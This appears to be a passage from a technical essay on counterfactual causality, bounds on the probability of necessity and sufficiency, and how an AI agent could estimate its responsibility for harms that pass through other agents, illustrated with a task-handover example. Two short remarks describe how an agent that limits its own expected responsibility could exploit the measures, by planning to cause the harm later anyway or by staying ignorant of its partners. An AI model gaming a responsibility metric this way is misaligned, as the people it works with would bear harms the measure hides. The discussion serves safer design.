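So far, we have assumed that the agent knows the miss rates exactly. With a limited number of trials, it can only estimate the ends of the range. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 1,921 experimental cases and 1,921 records are enough to estimate the bounds on PNS to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, whatever the true rates are. An earlier method required 6,147 of each. In two simulated examples, the average error fell below 0.05 with fewer than 300 of each.

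A margin of 0.05 is good enough for the handover agent but far too wide for a disaster with a probability of 0.001. To estimate the lower bound in the rare-disaster example, 0.0001, to within half its value, an agent would need about 5.8 million trials, split evenly between the two actions, by the usual formula for the difference between two proportions. It would cause or witness about 5,500 disasters during those trials.

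The upper bound is easier to limit. PNS can't be higher than p1, and if 3,000 trials of the action led to no disasters, the agent could be 95% confident that p1 was at most 0.001. So for rare disasters, an agent can often establish that its expected responsibility is small long before it can tell whether that responsibility is close to zero.

Sampling error also matters when the range is very narrow. In the worked case with the agent's habits, the true lower and upper bounds are both 0.3, so the estimated lower bound would be above the estimated upper bound in about half of all samples. The agent would need to put a margin of error around each estimate before concluding that the data are inconsistent with each other.

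### Sharing responsibility between two causes

An average can be identifiable even when the probabilities of the individual types of case are not. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, find an example in data on lung cancer, where the question is how much of the responsibility belongs to smoking and how much to asbestos when a worker exposed to both gets cancer. The risk was 0.12% for workers with neither exposure, 0.95% for smoking alone, 0.67% for asbestos alone and 4.51% for both.

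If neither factor ever prevents cancer, PN is 85% for smoking and 79% for asbestos. These add up to 164%, so calculating PN for each factor separately doesn't divide the responsibility between them. Many of these cancers occurred only because both factors were present, so removing either one would have prevented them.

Luo and colleagues instead sort the workers into types by what would have happened to them under each combination of exposures, and give each type a rule for sharing responsibility. They assume that there is no confounding and that neither exposure ever prevents cancer.

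| Type of worker | Share of cancers among workers with both exposures | Smoking's responsibility | Asbestos's responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer only with both | 66.7% to 78.9% | 50% | 50% |
| Cancer whenever they smoke | 6.2% to 18.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Cancer whenever exposed to asbestos | 0% to 12.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Cancer with either one | 0% to 12.2% | 50% | 50% |
| Cancer in any case | 2.7% | 0% | 0% |

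The data leave four of the five shares uncertain, but the average responsibility is exactly 51.77% for smoking and 45.57% for asbestos, with the remaining 2.66% belonging to neither.

The uncertainty cancels because the four uncertain shares can only change together. If "cancer with either one" is one percentage point more common, "cancer only with both" must be one point more common too, and the two types with a single cause must each be one point less common. Smoking gains half a point of responsibility from each of the first two types and loses a full point from the smoking-only type, so its total stays the same. The same kind of cancellation removed p from some scores in the handover table.

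If a rule doesn't balance in this way, the average can only be narrowed to a range. Luo and colleagues try a rule that treats the employer more harshly, which puts asbestos's share between 56.2% and 57.4%. With a rule that treats smoking more harshly, the share is between 35.2% and 36.5%. Each range is little more than one percentage point wide, but changing the rule moves the share by about 20 points, so in this example the choice of rule matters far more than the missing counterfactuals.

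### Using the upper bound as a substitute

Richens and colleagues defined expected harm using a full causal model. When the model is unknown, they suggest that the agent use experiments to calculate an upper bound on harm and subtract a penalty based on that bound. With the utilities used earlier, the expected harm of handing over is p, so its upper bound is 0.3.

Richens and colleagues say that using the upper bound guarantees the desired degree of caution. If the agent subtracts λ times the upper bound and still prefers an action to the default, the action's expected benefit must be more than 1 + λ times its expected harm, because the true harm can't exceed the bound.

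This guarantee applies to comparisons with the default, but not to the choice between two other actions. In their example of two treatments, only treatment 2 kills patients who would have lived without it. Survival is 50% without treatment and 80% with either one, so the upper bound on harm is min(0.5, 0.2) = 0.2 for both. An agent that uses this bound can't tell the treatments apart, although that was the reason for measuring harm.

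Subtracting the upper bound on expected harm instead of the true value can reverse the agent's choice. When treatment 2's survival rate rises to 82%, an agent that subtracts the true expected harm still picks treatment 1, as we saw earlier. If it subtracts the upper bounds (0.2 for treatment 1 and 0.18 for treatment 2), it scores the treatments at 0.60 and 0.64 and picks treatment 2.

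## Assumptions that turn the bounds into a single number

An agent that wants a single value for p must assume something about how Y_1 and Y_0 go together in the same case. Here are three simple assumptions for the handover example:

| Assumption | Meaning | p | Share of misses after a handover that it caused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monotonicity | Handing over never prevents a miss | 0.1 | 1/3 |
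| Independence | Y_1 carries no information about Y_0 | 0.24 | 0.8 |
| Opposition | No case would end in a miss either way | 0.3 | 1 |

All three fit the coin flips perfectly, so the agent needs other data, or some knowledge of how the second agent works, to choose between them.

### Monotonicity

If handing over never prevents a miss (monotonicity), the cell p − 0.1 in the handover table is zero, so p is 0.1. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, explain that monotonicity leaves three unknown cells and that three equations determine them: one for each miss rate and one that makes the cells add up to 1.

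Monotonicity holds for the broken link but not for the sleeping agent, because an extra job sometimes keeps the sleeping agent awake. If handing over prevents a miss in a share v of cases, p is 0.1 + v, so an agent that assumes monotonicity underestimates p by v.

Data can sometimes refute monotonicity. If handing over lowers the miss rate in any group of cases, it must prevent some misses there, which monotonicity rules out. In the earlier example with a busy or idle second agent, the miss rate when that agent was idle was 10% with the handover and 30% without it. Monotonicity is therefore false in that example, even though handing over raises the overall miss rate.

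*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) uses a more flexible definition, in which the direction depends on which action has the higher rate, and notes that it can also apply within groups. If it does here, handing over never prevents a miss when the second agent is busy and never causes one when it is idle. This makes p equal to 0.4 in the busy half of cases and 0 in the idle half. The average is 0.2, twice the estimate made without recording whether the second agent is busy.

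Another test uses the natural miss rate, the rate when the first agent follows its own habits. The outcome in each case is either Y_1 or Y_0, depending on whether the agent hands over. Under monotonicity, Y_1 is never below Y_0, so the outcome always lies between them and the natural rate must lie between 0.2 and 0.3. In the earlier example with habitual miss rates of 60% and 40%, the natural rate was 0.5, which is outside this range. The test therefore rejects monotonicity, correctly, because p was 0.3.

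Passing the test is weak evidence for monotonicity. If the agent hands over half the time, for reasons unrelated to the background conditions, its natural miss rate will be 0.25 with either the broken link or the sleeping agent, so monotonicity passes the test in both cases. Whenever the natural rate passes, some model with monotonicity fits the experiments and records exactly, so no other analysis of the same data could refute monotonicity.

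### A version that experiments can check

Testing whether an action raises the *rate* of an outcome is much easier than testing whether it ever prevents the outcome in a particular case. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies what we can learn from each kind of assumption about software that helps people label images. The software uses a classifier to shorten a list of 16 labels, and the person must choose from the shorter list. It does harm if the person would have been right without it but is wrong with the shorter list.

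They consider two assumptions about lists that contain the correct label:

- **Counterfactual monotonicity:** if a person would choose correctly from a longer list, the same person would also choose correctly from a shorter one in the same case.
- **Interventional monotonicity:** for any given image, people choose correctly from the shorter list at least as often as from the longer one.

Under counterfactual monotonicity, the software does harm only when the person would be right alone and the short list omits the correct label. Researchers can count these cases from people's unaided answers, without deploying the software. But no experiment can verify the assumption, because it compares two choices by the same person in the same case.

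Experiments can check interventional monotonicity, but this assumption gives only bounds on harm. The lower bound is the same count as before. The upper bound adds every case in which the person was wrong alone and the list contained the correct label. Under the assumption, people given a list containing the correct label are wrong no more often than they are alone, so the software can't do harm in these cases more often than people are wrong alone.

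Suppose a person labels 77 images out of 100 correctly without help. The short list omits the correct label for 2 of these 77 and contains it for 18 of the other 23. Harm is then 2% under counterfactual monotonicity, but could be anywhere from 2% to 20% under interventional monotonicity. Straitouri and colleagues report that the gap between their bounds was often large.

The study tested its method on 32,431 labels from 145 people working alone and 194,407 labels from 2,751 people choosing from short lists of labels. In its main experiments, which assume counterfactual monotonicity, all the systems that shortened the list did some harm. The settings with the highest accuracy did harm in more than 1% of cases. These figures leave out harm from lists that contained the correct label but led someone to choose a wrong label, because the assumption rules out such harm. The study advises caution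 about relying on the assumption when the stakes are high.

### Independence, opposition and the values between

If the two potential outcomes are independent, p is the chance of a miss with the handover times the chance of a catch without it, or 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The outcomes are usually not independent when a background condition, such as a broken network link, raises the chance of a miss under both actions.

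Assuming independence can also give different answers depending on which variables the agent records. In the busy and idle example, assuming independence within each group gives p = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 when the second agent is busy and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 when it is idle. These average to 0.26, while assuming independence overall gives 0.24, so the outcomes can't be independent both within the groups and overall.

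The coin flips can't refute independence, because any two miss rates are compatible with it, but data that narrow the range for p might. For example, the earlier records with habitual miss rates of 50% and 30% put p at 0.2 or more, which refutes monotonicity but not independence. If records of the network link showed that p was 0.1, they would refute independence.

Opposition gives the highest p consistent with the coin flips, so it is a natural worst case. It is false if the second agent ever misses a command that it would have missed either way. Data that lower the upper bound below 0.3 would refute it.

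Wu and Wang describe a more general approach, which is to assume a value for the correlation ρ between the two potential outcomes. In the handover example,

p = 0.24 − 0.183ρ.

The correlation ρ is 0 under independence, about 0.76 under monotonicity, and about −0.33 under opposition. An agent that isn't confident enough to choose one value could assume only that ρ isn't negative, which puts p between 0.1 and 0.24. Wu and Wang cite earlier work that found it often reasonable in practice to assume a positive correlation, though the sleeping agent is an exception.

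### More than two outcomes

Suppose the second agent can stop promptly, stop late or miss the command:

| | Prompt stop | Late stop | Miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without handover | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| With handover | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ratio | 0.8 | 1 | 1.5 |

An engineer could simulate this by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into one section per outcome and drawing a single random number. Oberst and Sontag show that the order of the sections can change the counterfactual outcome. In their example with four outcomes, changing the action leaves the probability of the observed outcome the same and makes another outcome less likely. With one ordering, the simulator switches to this less likely outcome, while with another it switches to an outcome that has become more likely. Both orderings give the right probabilities for each action.

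Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability to rule out the strange switch. If outcome i happened under one action, outcome j could have happened instead under another action only if switching actions multiplies the probability of j by more than that of i. In the table, handing over can turn a prompt stop into a late stop or a miss, and a late stop into a miss, but it can't turn a miss into anything else.

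With only two outcomes, stability reduces to monotonicity. Handing over multiplies the chance of a miss by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 and the chance of a catch by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. A miss without the handover therefore can't become a catch with it, so p is 0.1.

With three outcomes, stability allows six types of case, but the probabilities in the table supply only five independent equations. One number remains free. Let t be the chance that handing over turns a prompt stop into a miss:

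| Without handover | With handover | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | Prompt | 0.4 |
| Prompt | Late | 0.1 − t |
| Prompt | Miss | t |
| Late | Late | 0.2 + t |
| Late | Miss | 0.1 − t |
| Miss | Miss | 0.2 |

Here t can be anything from 0 to 0.1. The chance that handing over causes a miss is 0.1 for every t, because t cancels. But the chance that it makes the response worse in any way is 0.2 − t, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.2.

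Oberst and Sontag settle on one value by using the Gumbel-max model, which works like this:

1. For each outcome, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculate g = −log(−log u). This is called a Gumbel variable.
2. Add the logarithm of the outcome's probability under the chosen action.
3. Select the outcome with the highest total.
4. To find the outcome under another action, keep the same Gumbel variables and change only the probabilities.

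For example, suppose the Gumbel variables are 0.3 for a prompt stop, 0.1 for a late stop and 1.1 for a miss:

| | Prompt stop | Late stop | Miss | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total without handover | −0.39 | −1.10 | −0.51 | Prompt stop |
| Total with handover | −0.62 | −1.10 | −0.10 | Miss |

The model selects each outcome with the right probability. It always satisfies stability because the Gumbel variables stay fixed, so one outcome can overtake another only if its probability grows by a larger factor than the other's. To analyze a past case, the engineer can draw many sets of Gumbel variables and keep only those that reproduce what happened.

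In the three-outcome example, the Gumbel-max model gives t ≈ 0.073, so handing over makes the response worse with probability 0.127. A model with t = 0.02 would also satisfy stability and predict the same experimental results, but handing over would make the response worse with probability 0.18. Stability alone therefore doesn't determine every counterfactual for two particular actions. Oberst and Sontag leave open whether any other general mechanism satisfies stability and can reproduce every set of probabilities.

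Experiments can't refute stability, because the Gumbel-max model can reproduce the results of any two actions. Records of the agent's habits can sometimes refute it, as the natural-rate test shows for two outcomes. Stability would be false if, for example, an extra job kept the second agent awake and turned a miss into a prompt stop.

### Outcomes on a continuous scale

Suppose the first agent measures how many seconds the second agent takes to stop. The simplest assumption is *additive noise*, which means the delay is the sum of a term that depends only on the action and a term that depends only on the background noise. Handing over then adds the same amount to the delay in every case. If the average delay is 26 seconds with a handover and 20 without one, a command that took 45 seconds after a handover would have taken 39 without it.

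The additive noise assumption would be false if handing over added more delay when the network was busy than when it was quiet. Data can refute the assumption, because it implies that the delays under the two actions have the same distribution except for a shift. If the delays are more spread out after a handover, the noise isn't additive.

Matching the distribution of outcomes under each action doesn't confirm this assumption. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives an example in which the outcome under one action is U, a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The outcome under the other action could be U again or 1 − U, and its distribution is the same either way. But if the first action led to an outcome of 0.9, the second would have led to 0.9 in one model and 0.1 in the other.

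A more flexible assumption is *invertible noise*, under which each outcome corresponds to exactly one value of the noise for a given action. An agent can then work out the noise from the outcome and reuse it for another action. But U and 1 − U are both invertible functions of the noise U, so invertibility doesn't determine the counterfactual either. The usual extra assumption is *rank preservation*, which means that a case keeps the same percentile under both actions, so a case with one of the longest delays under one action would also have one of the longest under the other.

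Any two continuous distributions can be matched by percentile, so comparing the distributions of delays with and without a handover can't refute rank preservation. Adding a covariate to the comparison can refute it. For example, if the delays when the second agent is busy are mostly among the longest after a handover and mostly among the shortest without one, the ranks must have changed.

If a miss is a delay above some limit, rank preservation, additive noise, stability and monotonicity all give p = 0.1. Their agreement does not confirm this value, because all four assumptions rule out cases in which an extra job prevents a miss. With the sleeping agent, these make up 20% of all cases.

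### When two models agree on every counterfactual

An agent doesn't have to know what the background noise really is to answer counterfactual questions. Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, define a relation between models that makes this precise. Two models are exogenously isomorphic if they share a causal order and there is a one-to-one way to relabel each variable's noise so that:

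- the relabelling turns the noise distribution of one model into that of the other, and
- each equation gives the same result with the relabelled noise, whatever values the variable's causes have.

Chen and Du prove that such models give the same result for every counterfactual. Each value of the noise in one model corresponds to a value in the other that produces the same outcomes under every intervention, so every combination of potential outcomes has the same probability in both.

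The same relabelling must work for every action. If an engineer replaces U with 1 − U in both rules of the aligned simulator, p is still 0.1. Replacing it only in the rule for handing over raises p to 0.3, as in the opposed simulator. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that any invertible generative model allows this kind of relabelling.

Chen and Du also give conditions under which ordinary records determine every counterfactual without experiments. The researcher has to know the causal order, and each variable must have its own independent noise. Each variable must also either always increase or always decrease with its noise, whatever values its causes take. If a variable has several components, they must follow a similar rule in a fixed order.

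These conditions are strong. Independent noise rules out hidden common causes, and the proof requires continuous variables that can take any real value. The proof could apply to a suitably rescaled delay or queue length, but not to a yes-or-no outcome such as a miss.

Chen and Du tested neural networks built on these conditions, using 50 artificial datasets with three to eight variables each. One type of network had an average counterfactual error of 0.46. The error rose to 0.79 with the causal order reversed, 0.67 without the monotonic structure and 0.53 without independent noise. The datasets satisfied the conditions by design, so the tests show that networks can use the conditions when they hold, but don't measure how often they hold in practice.

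### Carrying a prediction error over to another action

*Counterfactual World Models* applies additive noise to learned world models. Suppose a boat chooses a heading while a hidden current pushes it. The world model predicts that it will end up 10 metres north, but it ends up 12 metres north. For a different heading, the model predicts 4 metres north. The method assumes that the current would have added the same 2 metres, so its answer is 6. In general,

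estimated outcome under a' = observed outcome + prediction for a' − prediction for a.

This rule requires no retraining and only two predictions from the existing model. If those predictions are correct, it is exact whenever the noise is additive, and it is the only rule that is exact in every additive world. If the predictions are correct but the noise is not additive, the rule's average squared error equals the variance, across possible disturbances, in the effect of changing the action.

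According to the study, physics often makes this variance small. If the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, each changes the other's effect only through the movement it has already caused, which is small over a short time. Under some further conditions, halving the duration cuts the unexplained share of the variance due to the disturbance to about a quarter of its previous value.

The researchers tested the method on images from physics simulators, which they could rerun with the same hidden disturbance and a different action. The scores are the share of the variance in the true counterfactual outcome that each method explained:

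| Method | Four simulators (robot hand, ball in cup, robot arm, liquid transport) | Underwater vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World model with the error carried over | 86–96% | 71–74%, or 90–94% with 16 times the data |
| Same world model alone | 38–46% on the standard data | Below the perfect simulator |
| Perfect simulator that doesn't use the observed outcome | 49–51% | 52% |

When the researchers carried over an error from a *different* disturbance, the score on the four simulators was at most 6%, so the improvement came from information about the particular case. In another test, a planner had to find the action that would have reached a goal under the disturbance that had just occurred. It succeeded in 35–69% of cases with the correction, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had the true simulator but not the observed outcome.

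The method failed where the theory predicted it would. When a fault in the robot hand changed the effect of a command in proportion to the command's size, the corrected model scored 11% or less, while the uncorrected one scored 41–42%. When a robot might or might not touch a block, carrying over the error worsened predictions of the block's speed, even when the simulator supplied exact average predictions.

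Ordinary records can reveal some of these failures, because a disturbance that scales with the command usually makes outcomes more spread out for larger commands. But they can't show that the method is safe to use. In the example with U and 1 − U, the spread is identical, yet carrying over the error gives four times the squared error of ignoring the observed outcome.

The method also doesn't work on a yes-or-no outcome such as a miss. If a miss is coded as 1 and a catch as 0, then after a handover and a miss, the estimated outcome without the handover is 1 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Read as a probability, this means 90% of these misses would have happened anyway, but the coin flips show that at most two-thirds would have. After a handover and a catch, the estimate is −0.1, which can't be a probability. The noise can't be additive here, because handing over would then have to change the outcome by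 the average effect of 0.1 in every case, and it can only change it by −1, 0 or 1.

The agent could apply the assumption to delays instead. Before it acts, it has no prediction error to carry over, so it would need a world model that predicts the whole distribution of delays, not just the average. It could then draw delays after a handover from that distribution, subtract the predicted effect of handing over from each, and count how often this brings the delay below the limit for a miss.

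## Responsibility over many steps and through other agents

So far, the bad outcome has been a single event, the missed command. But whether an action ends in harm often depends on what another agent does next. That agent's response adds another equation to the model, with its own background noise. To estimate its own responsibility, the first agent has to know how the other agent would have responded to a different action in the same case.

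### A chance to repair the miss

Suppose that the second agent rereads its messages some time after the operator sends the stop command. If it missed the command, it may notice and stop late. The bad outcome is now a *lasting miss*, one that the second agent never repairs. The first agent runs more coin-flip trials and gets these results:

| | Chance of a miss | Share of misses repaired | Chance of a lasting miss |
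| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With handover | 0.3 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| Without handover | 0.2 | 1/2 | 0.1 |

On the simplest measure, the expected responsibility for handing over is the chance that a lasting miss would occur with the handover but not without it. The usual bounds put this between 0.1 and 0.2. Two kinds of case count towards it:

- The second agent misses the command only with the handover and doesn't repair the miss. To know how common this is, the first agent needs p and the repair rate for the misses that the handover causes, which may differ from the rate for other misses.
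- The second agent misses the command either way, but would repair the miss only without the extra job. This depends on a new coupling, between the second agent's two possible responses in the same case.

If the sleeping-agent story is true, no case ends in a miss either way, so only the first kind occurs and the expected responsibility is exactly 0.2. If the broken-link story is true, the answer depends on the repairs. Here are two patterns that fit all the trials:

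| Background condition | Miss | Repairs, pattern A | Repairs, pattern B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Either way | Never | Only without handover |
| 2 | Either way | Always | Only with handover |
| 3 | Only with handover | Never | Never |
| **Expected responsibility** | | **0.1** | **0.2** |

Learning p would not narrow the range in the broken-link world, because p is 0.1 in both patterns. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's δ is 0.1 throughout.

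### Writing other agents into the causal model

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show how to set up such a causal model in general. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the decentralised, partially observable version, several agents act at once and each sees only part of the state. Triantafyllou and colleagues replace every probability in this process, including those in the agents' policies, with a fixed function and a noise term. For agent i at time t,

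action = g(information, noise),

where the information is whatever the agent bases its choice on. They can then change one action in a particular case and recalculate what follows with the same noise.

The noise terms are independent. In the handover example, this means the second agent's chance of repairing a miss can't depend on why it missed the command, unless the model records the reason. The range in the broken-link world then shrinks from 0.1–0.2 to 0.1–0.17. It doesn't shrink to a single value because the second agent's two responses in the same case can still be correlated in different ways.

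Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that the choice among models that fit the same process can strongly affect claims about causes. They use the Gumbel-max model in their experiments. They also assume that the investigator knows every agent's policy and the noise in each case, and say that the method would be more useful in practice if it worked without these assumptions.

Even with a complete model, other agents' responses make it harder to say what counts as a cause. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Halpern's later test counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition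 that does not count the bodyguard's choice as a cause. It allows an action to be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the alternative scenario. It treats actions that respond to changed information as accompanying circumstances, and it requires that the cause and these circumstances together include nothing unnecessary.

Triantafyllou and colleagues calculate an agent's degree of responsibility by modifying a version of Chockler and Halpern's measure. For each cause, that version divides the number of the agent's own actions in the cause by the total number of actions that would have to change for the outcome to be different, including accompanying actions outside the cause. The agent's degree is the highest result. Under this measure, an assassin who poisons a glass has a degree of 1/2 if he would otherwise have poisoned it later, and 1 if he had no such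 plan. An agent that limits its own responsibility could therefore stay within the limit by planning to do the harm later anyway. They remove this incentive by not counting the agent's own accompanying actions, which makes the assassin's degree 1 in both cases. They also replace the highest result with a weighted average over all the causes.

They tested the definitions on 250 games of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid cards for prizes, that a team of two agents failed to win against two opponents. In one five-card game that ended in a 0–0 draw, 19 different minimal sets of changes would have won the game, and which agent bore most of the responsibility depended on which details the formula counted. In half of the six-card games, Halpern's later test misclassified at least two of the agents' 12 choices because it treated responses to changed circumstances as causes. In the most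 affected games, correcting the tests' errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a combined 50% to 112%, depending on the formula.

### How much of the effect runs through the other agent

A handover can lead to a lasting miss by causing the miss or by making the second agent less likely to repair it. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, separate the part of an action's effect that runs through chosen agents' later actions. If we treat the miss as an event and the repair as the second agent's choice, their definition compares three versions of the same case:

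1. The first agent hands over the job.
2. The first agent keeps the job.
3. The first agent keeps the job, but the second agent makes the repair choice that it would have made in version 1. Any other agents act as in version 2.

The effect through the second agent is the chance of a lasting miss in version 3 minus the chance in version 2.

In the broken-link world, with independent noise, misses occur in 0.2 of cases in version 3, and the second agent leaves two-thirds of them unrepaired. The chance of a lasting miss is therefore 0.133, which is 0.033 higher than the 0.1 in version 2, and this difference is the effect through the second agent. In the sleeping-agent world, no case ends in a miss both with and without the handover. The second agent therefore has nothing to repair in version 1 and makes no repair in version 3. All the misses in version 3 last, so the effect through the second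 agent is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The total effect of handing over is 0.1 in both worlds, but a third of it runs through the second agent's repairs in the broken-link world, compared with all of it in the sleeping-agent world.

*Agent-Specific Effects* proves that this is a general problem. If the outcome comes more than one step after the action, neither records nor experiments identify the effect through other agents, even as an average over all cases. The counterfactual version, which is the effect in one past case, isn't identifiable either without further assumptions.

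The study identifies the counterfactual version under two assumptions. The noise terms must be independent, and each variable must be *noise-monotonic*. This means that the variable's values have an order in which more noise never leads to a lower value, whatever the variable's causes are. The chance that X would be x under causes a and x' under causes b is then

max(0, min(P(X ≤ x | a), P(X ≤ x' | b)) − max(P(X < x | a), P(X < x' | b))).

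This gives min(1, 0.8) − max(0.7, 0) = 0.1 for a miss with the handover and a catch without it. The assumption therefore gives the same result as the aligned simulator and ordinary monotonicity. Applying it to the repairs as well gives an expected responsibility of 0.1 for a lasting miss, again the lowest value that the trials allow.

Any process of this kind has a noise-monotonic model that fits it, whatever order the analyst chooses for the values. Data on the process therefore can't refute the assumption or identify the correct order. With two values, the choice doesn't matter, because reversing an order only relabels the noise. With three values, such as moving up, down or straight on, three orders can give different answers, not counting reversals. In a simulation of six agents moving through a network, using the wrong order could cause large errors, while reversing the correct order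 caused little error, as expected.

In another simulation, an AI recommended treatments for sepsis and a clinician could override them. The researchers looked for single changes of action that would have given a failed treatment at least an 80% chance of success. Even when the clinician had fairly high trust in the AI, close to 40% of such changes to the AI's actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician's responses. An analyst who looked only at the total effect might conclude that the AI should have recommended a better treatment, even though the main benefit would have come from the clinician's response.

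### Dividing the whole effect

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide an action's total effect into a part that runs through all the agents' later choices and a part that runs through the state of the world. In the handover example, the total effect is the difference between versions 1 and 2. Version 3 splits it in two:

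total effect = (version 3 − version 2) + (version 1 − version 3).

The first part is the effect through the second agent's choices, and the second part is what the handover adds once those choices are in place. In the broken-link world this gives 0.1 = 0.033 + 0.067, and in the sleeping-agent world 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.

When several agents respond, their separate effects generally don't add up to the first part. Across 8,728 changes of action in the sepsis simulation, the discrepancy was as large as 95%. The study therefore divides the first part between the agents using the Shapley value, a standard method that adds agents one at a time, records how much each changes the total, and averages these changes over every possible order. For the second part, the study gives more weight to a state if knowing the noise at that step would make the effect easier to predict.

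In one simulated case, a clinician followed the AI's advice and the treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden the advice at step 10, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. Of this, 0.374 comes from the override's effect on later choices by the clinician and the AI, and 0.446 comes from its effect on the patient's condition. The study suggests that if the clinician couldn't have been expected to predict the AI's responses, the clinician should receive only 73.5% of the blame.

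This is reasonable for a clinician who has never worked with that version of the AI. But an agent that limits its own expected responsibility could exploit the rule by learning as little as possible about its partners. A designer would have to base the discount on what the agent should have been able to predict rather than on what it did predict.

The percentages also depend on the assumption of noise monotonicity. According to the study, such assumptions often fail in practice, and bounds on the counterfactual probabilities could be used instead.

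### Bounds for each step

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, derive such bounds for a process with known probabilities. Given one observed step, they bound how likely a different step would have been in the same case, from another state or under another action. A direct search over causal models would have to consider every possible pattern of responses, and there are 10^40 of these with only 10 states and 4 actions. Lally and colleagues prove that simple formulas give the same bounds.

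Let q be the probability of the step that occurred, and r the ordinary probability of the alternative step. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability lies between

max(0, (q + r − 1)/q) and min(1, r/q).

For a miss after a handover, q is 0.3, and for a catch without a handover, r is 0.8. The formulas give a range of 1/3 to 1, the same as the earlier range for the probability of necessity.

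The main version adds two assumptions. The first is counterfactual stability, applied to the observed step. The second is that observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual, and that not observing a possible outcome can't make it more likely. In the handover example, this rules out a negative correlation between the two potential outcomes, which lowers the top of the range from 1 to 0.8. It also rules out the sleeping agent. Lally and colleagues let users drop either assumption where it doesn't fit.

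They measured the average width of the bounds for a single step in several simulated environments:

| Environment | No added assumptions | Both assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid world, little randomness | 0.100 | 0.082 |
| Aircraft control | 0.190 | 0.180 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.140 | 0.138 |
| Frozen lake | 0.359 | 0.307 |
| Grid world, much randomness | 0.646 | 0.552 |

The assumptions narrow the bounds only slightly. The amount of randomness affects the bounds' width much more, because the possible couplings differ little when an outcome is nearly certain.

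An agent usually has to estimate the probabilities too. An extension from October 2026, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026), replaces each known probability with a confidence interval. Its bounds cover every process within these intervals and every causal model that fits each process. If the intervals contain the true process with 90% confidence, the counterfactual bounds are correct with at least 90% confidence.

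They tested this in the grid world with little randomness, by asking what total reward a better policy would have earned in cases where the agent followed a worse one. These are the average bounds over 100 cases:

| Knowledge of the probabilities | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated from 10,000 paths | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| Estimated from 100,000 paths | 228 | 392 | 164 |
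| Estimated from 1,000,000 paths | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| Exact | 249 | 387 | 138 |

The policy's true average reward is 333, which lies within all four ranges. More data narrows the ranges towards a width of 138, but not below it, because the couplings are unknown.

Lally and colleagues also look for the fewest action changes that would have guaranteed a given expected reward under every model within the bounds. They describe this as a counterpart to actual causes for an investigator who doesn't know the equations or the noise. In one case where the agent walked into a fire, changing one action would have avoided the fire in most of the counterfactual paths, and changing two would have let over 60% of them reach the goal. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes were needed.

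### How the range changes with the number of steps

According to Lally and colleagues, loose bounds on single steps can quickly compound over a longer process. How much they do so depends on the question. Suppose the first agent hands over several jobs, with a separate stop command and independent noise each time. Its responsibility for each miss is between 0.1 and 0.3, as before:

| Handovers | Expected number of misses caused | Chance of causing at least one |
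| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.19 to 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.41 to 0.83 |
| 20 | 2 to 6 | 0.88 to 0.999 |

The range for the number of misses widens in proportion to the number of handovers. The range for the probability of causing at least one miss is widest at about five handovers, then narrows as both bounds approach 1. The probability that *every* handover causes a miss becomes very small, but the ratio of its upper bound to its lower bound triples with each handover and reaches 243 after five. An extra step can also reduce the uncertainty. When the second agent could repair some misses, the range narrowed from 0.1–0.3 to 0.1–0.2.

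The method of calculation can widen the range further. The October extension bounds each transition separately, so its worst case may combine probabilities that no single causal model could produce. Its guarantees remain valid but are sometimes more cautious than necessary.

When the alternative path moves far from what actually happened, the observed case may stop influencing the answer, so that a question on rung three gets an answer from rung two, as Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*. In the Gumbel-max model, this happens whenever the actual and alternative steps have no possible next state in common. Suppose the observed step and the alternative step each had probability 0.5. The Gumbel-max model gives the alternative a counterfactual probability of 0.5, but other models that fit the data give anything from 0 to 1.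 Lally and colleagues' two assumptions don't narrow this range, because they apply only when the steps share a possible next state. A single model can therefore give a precise answer where the data provide the least information about the case.

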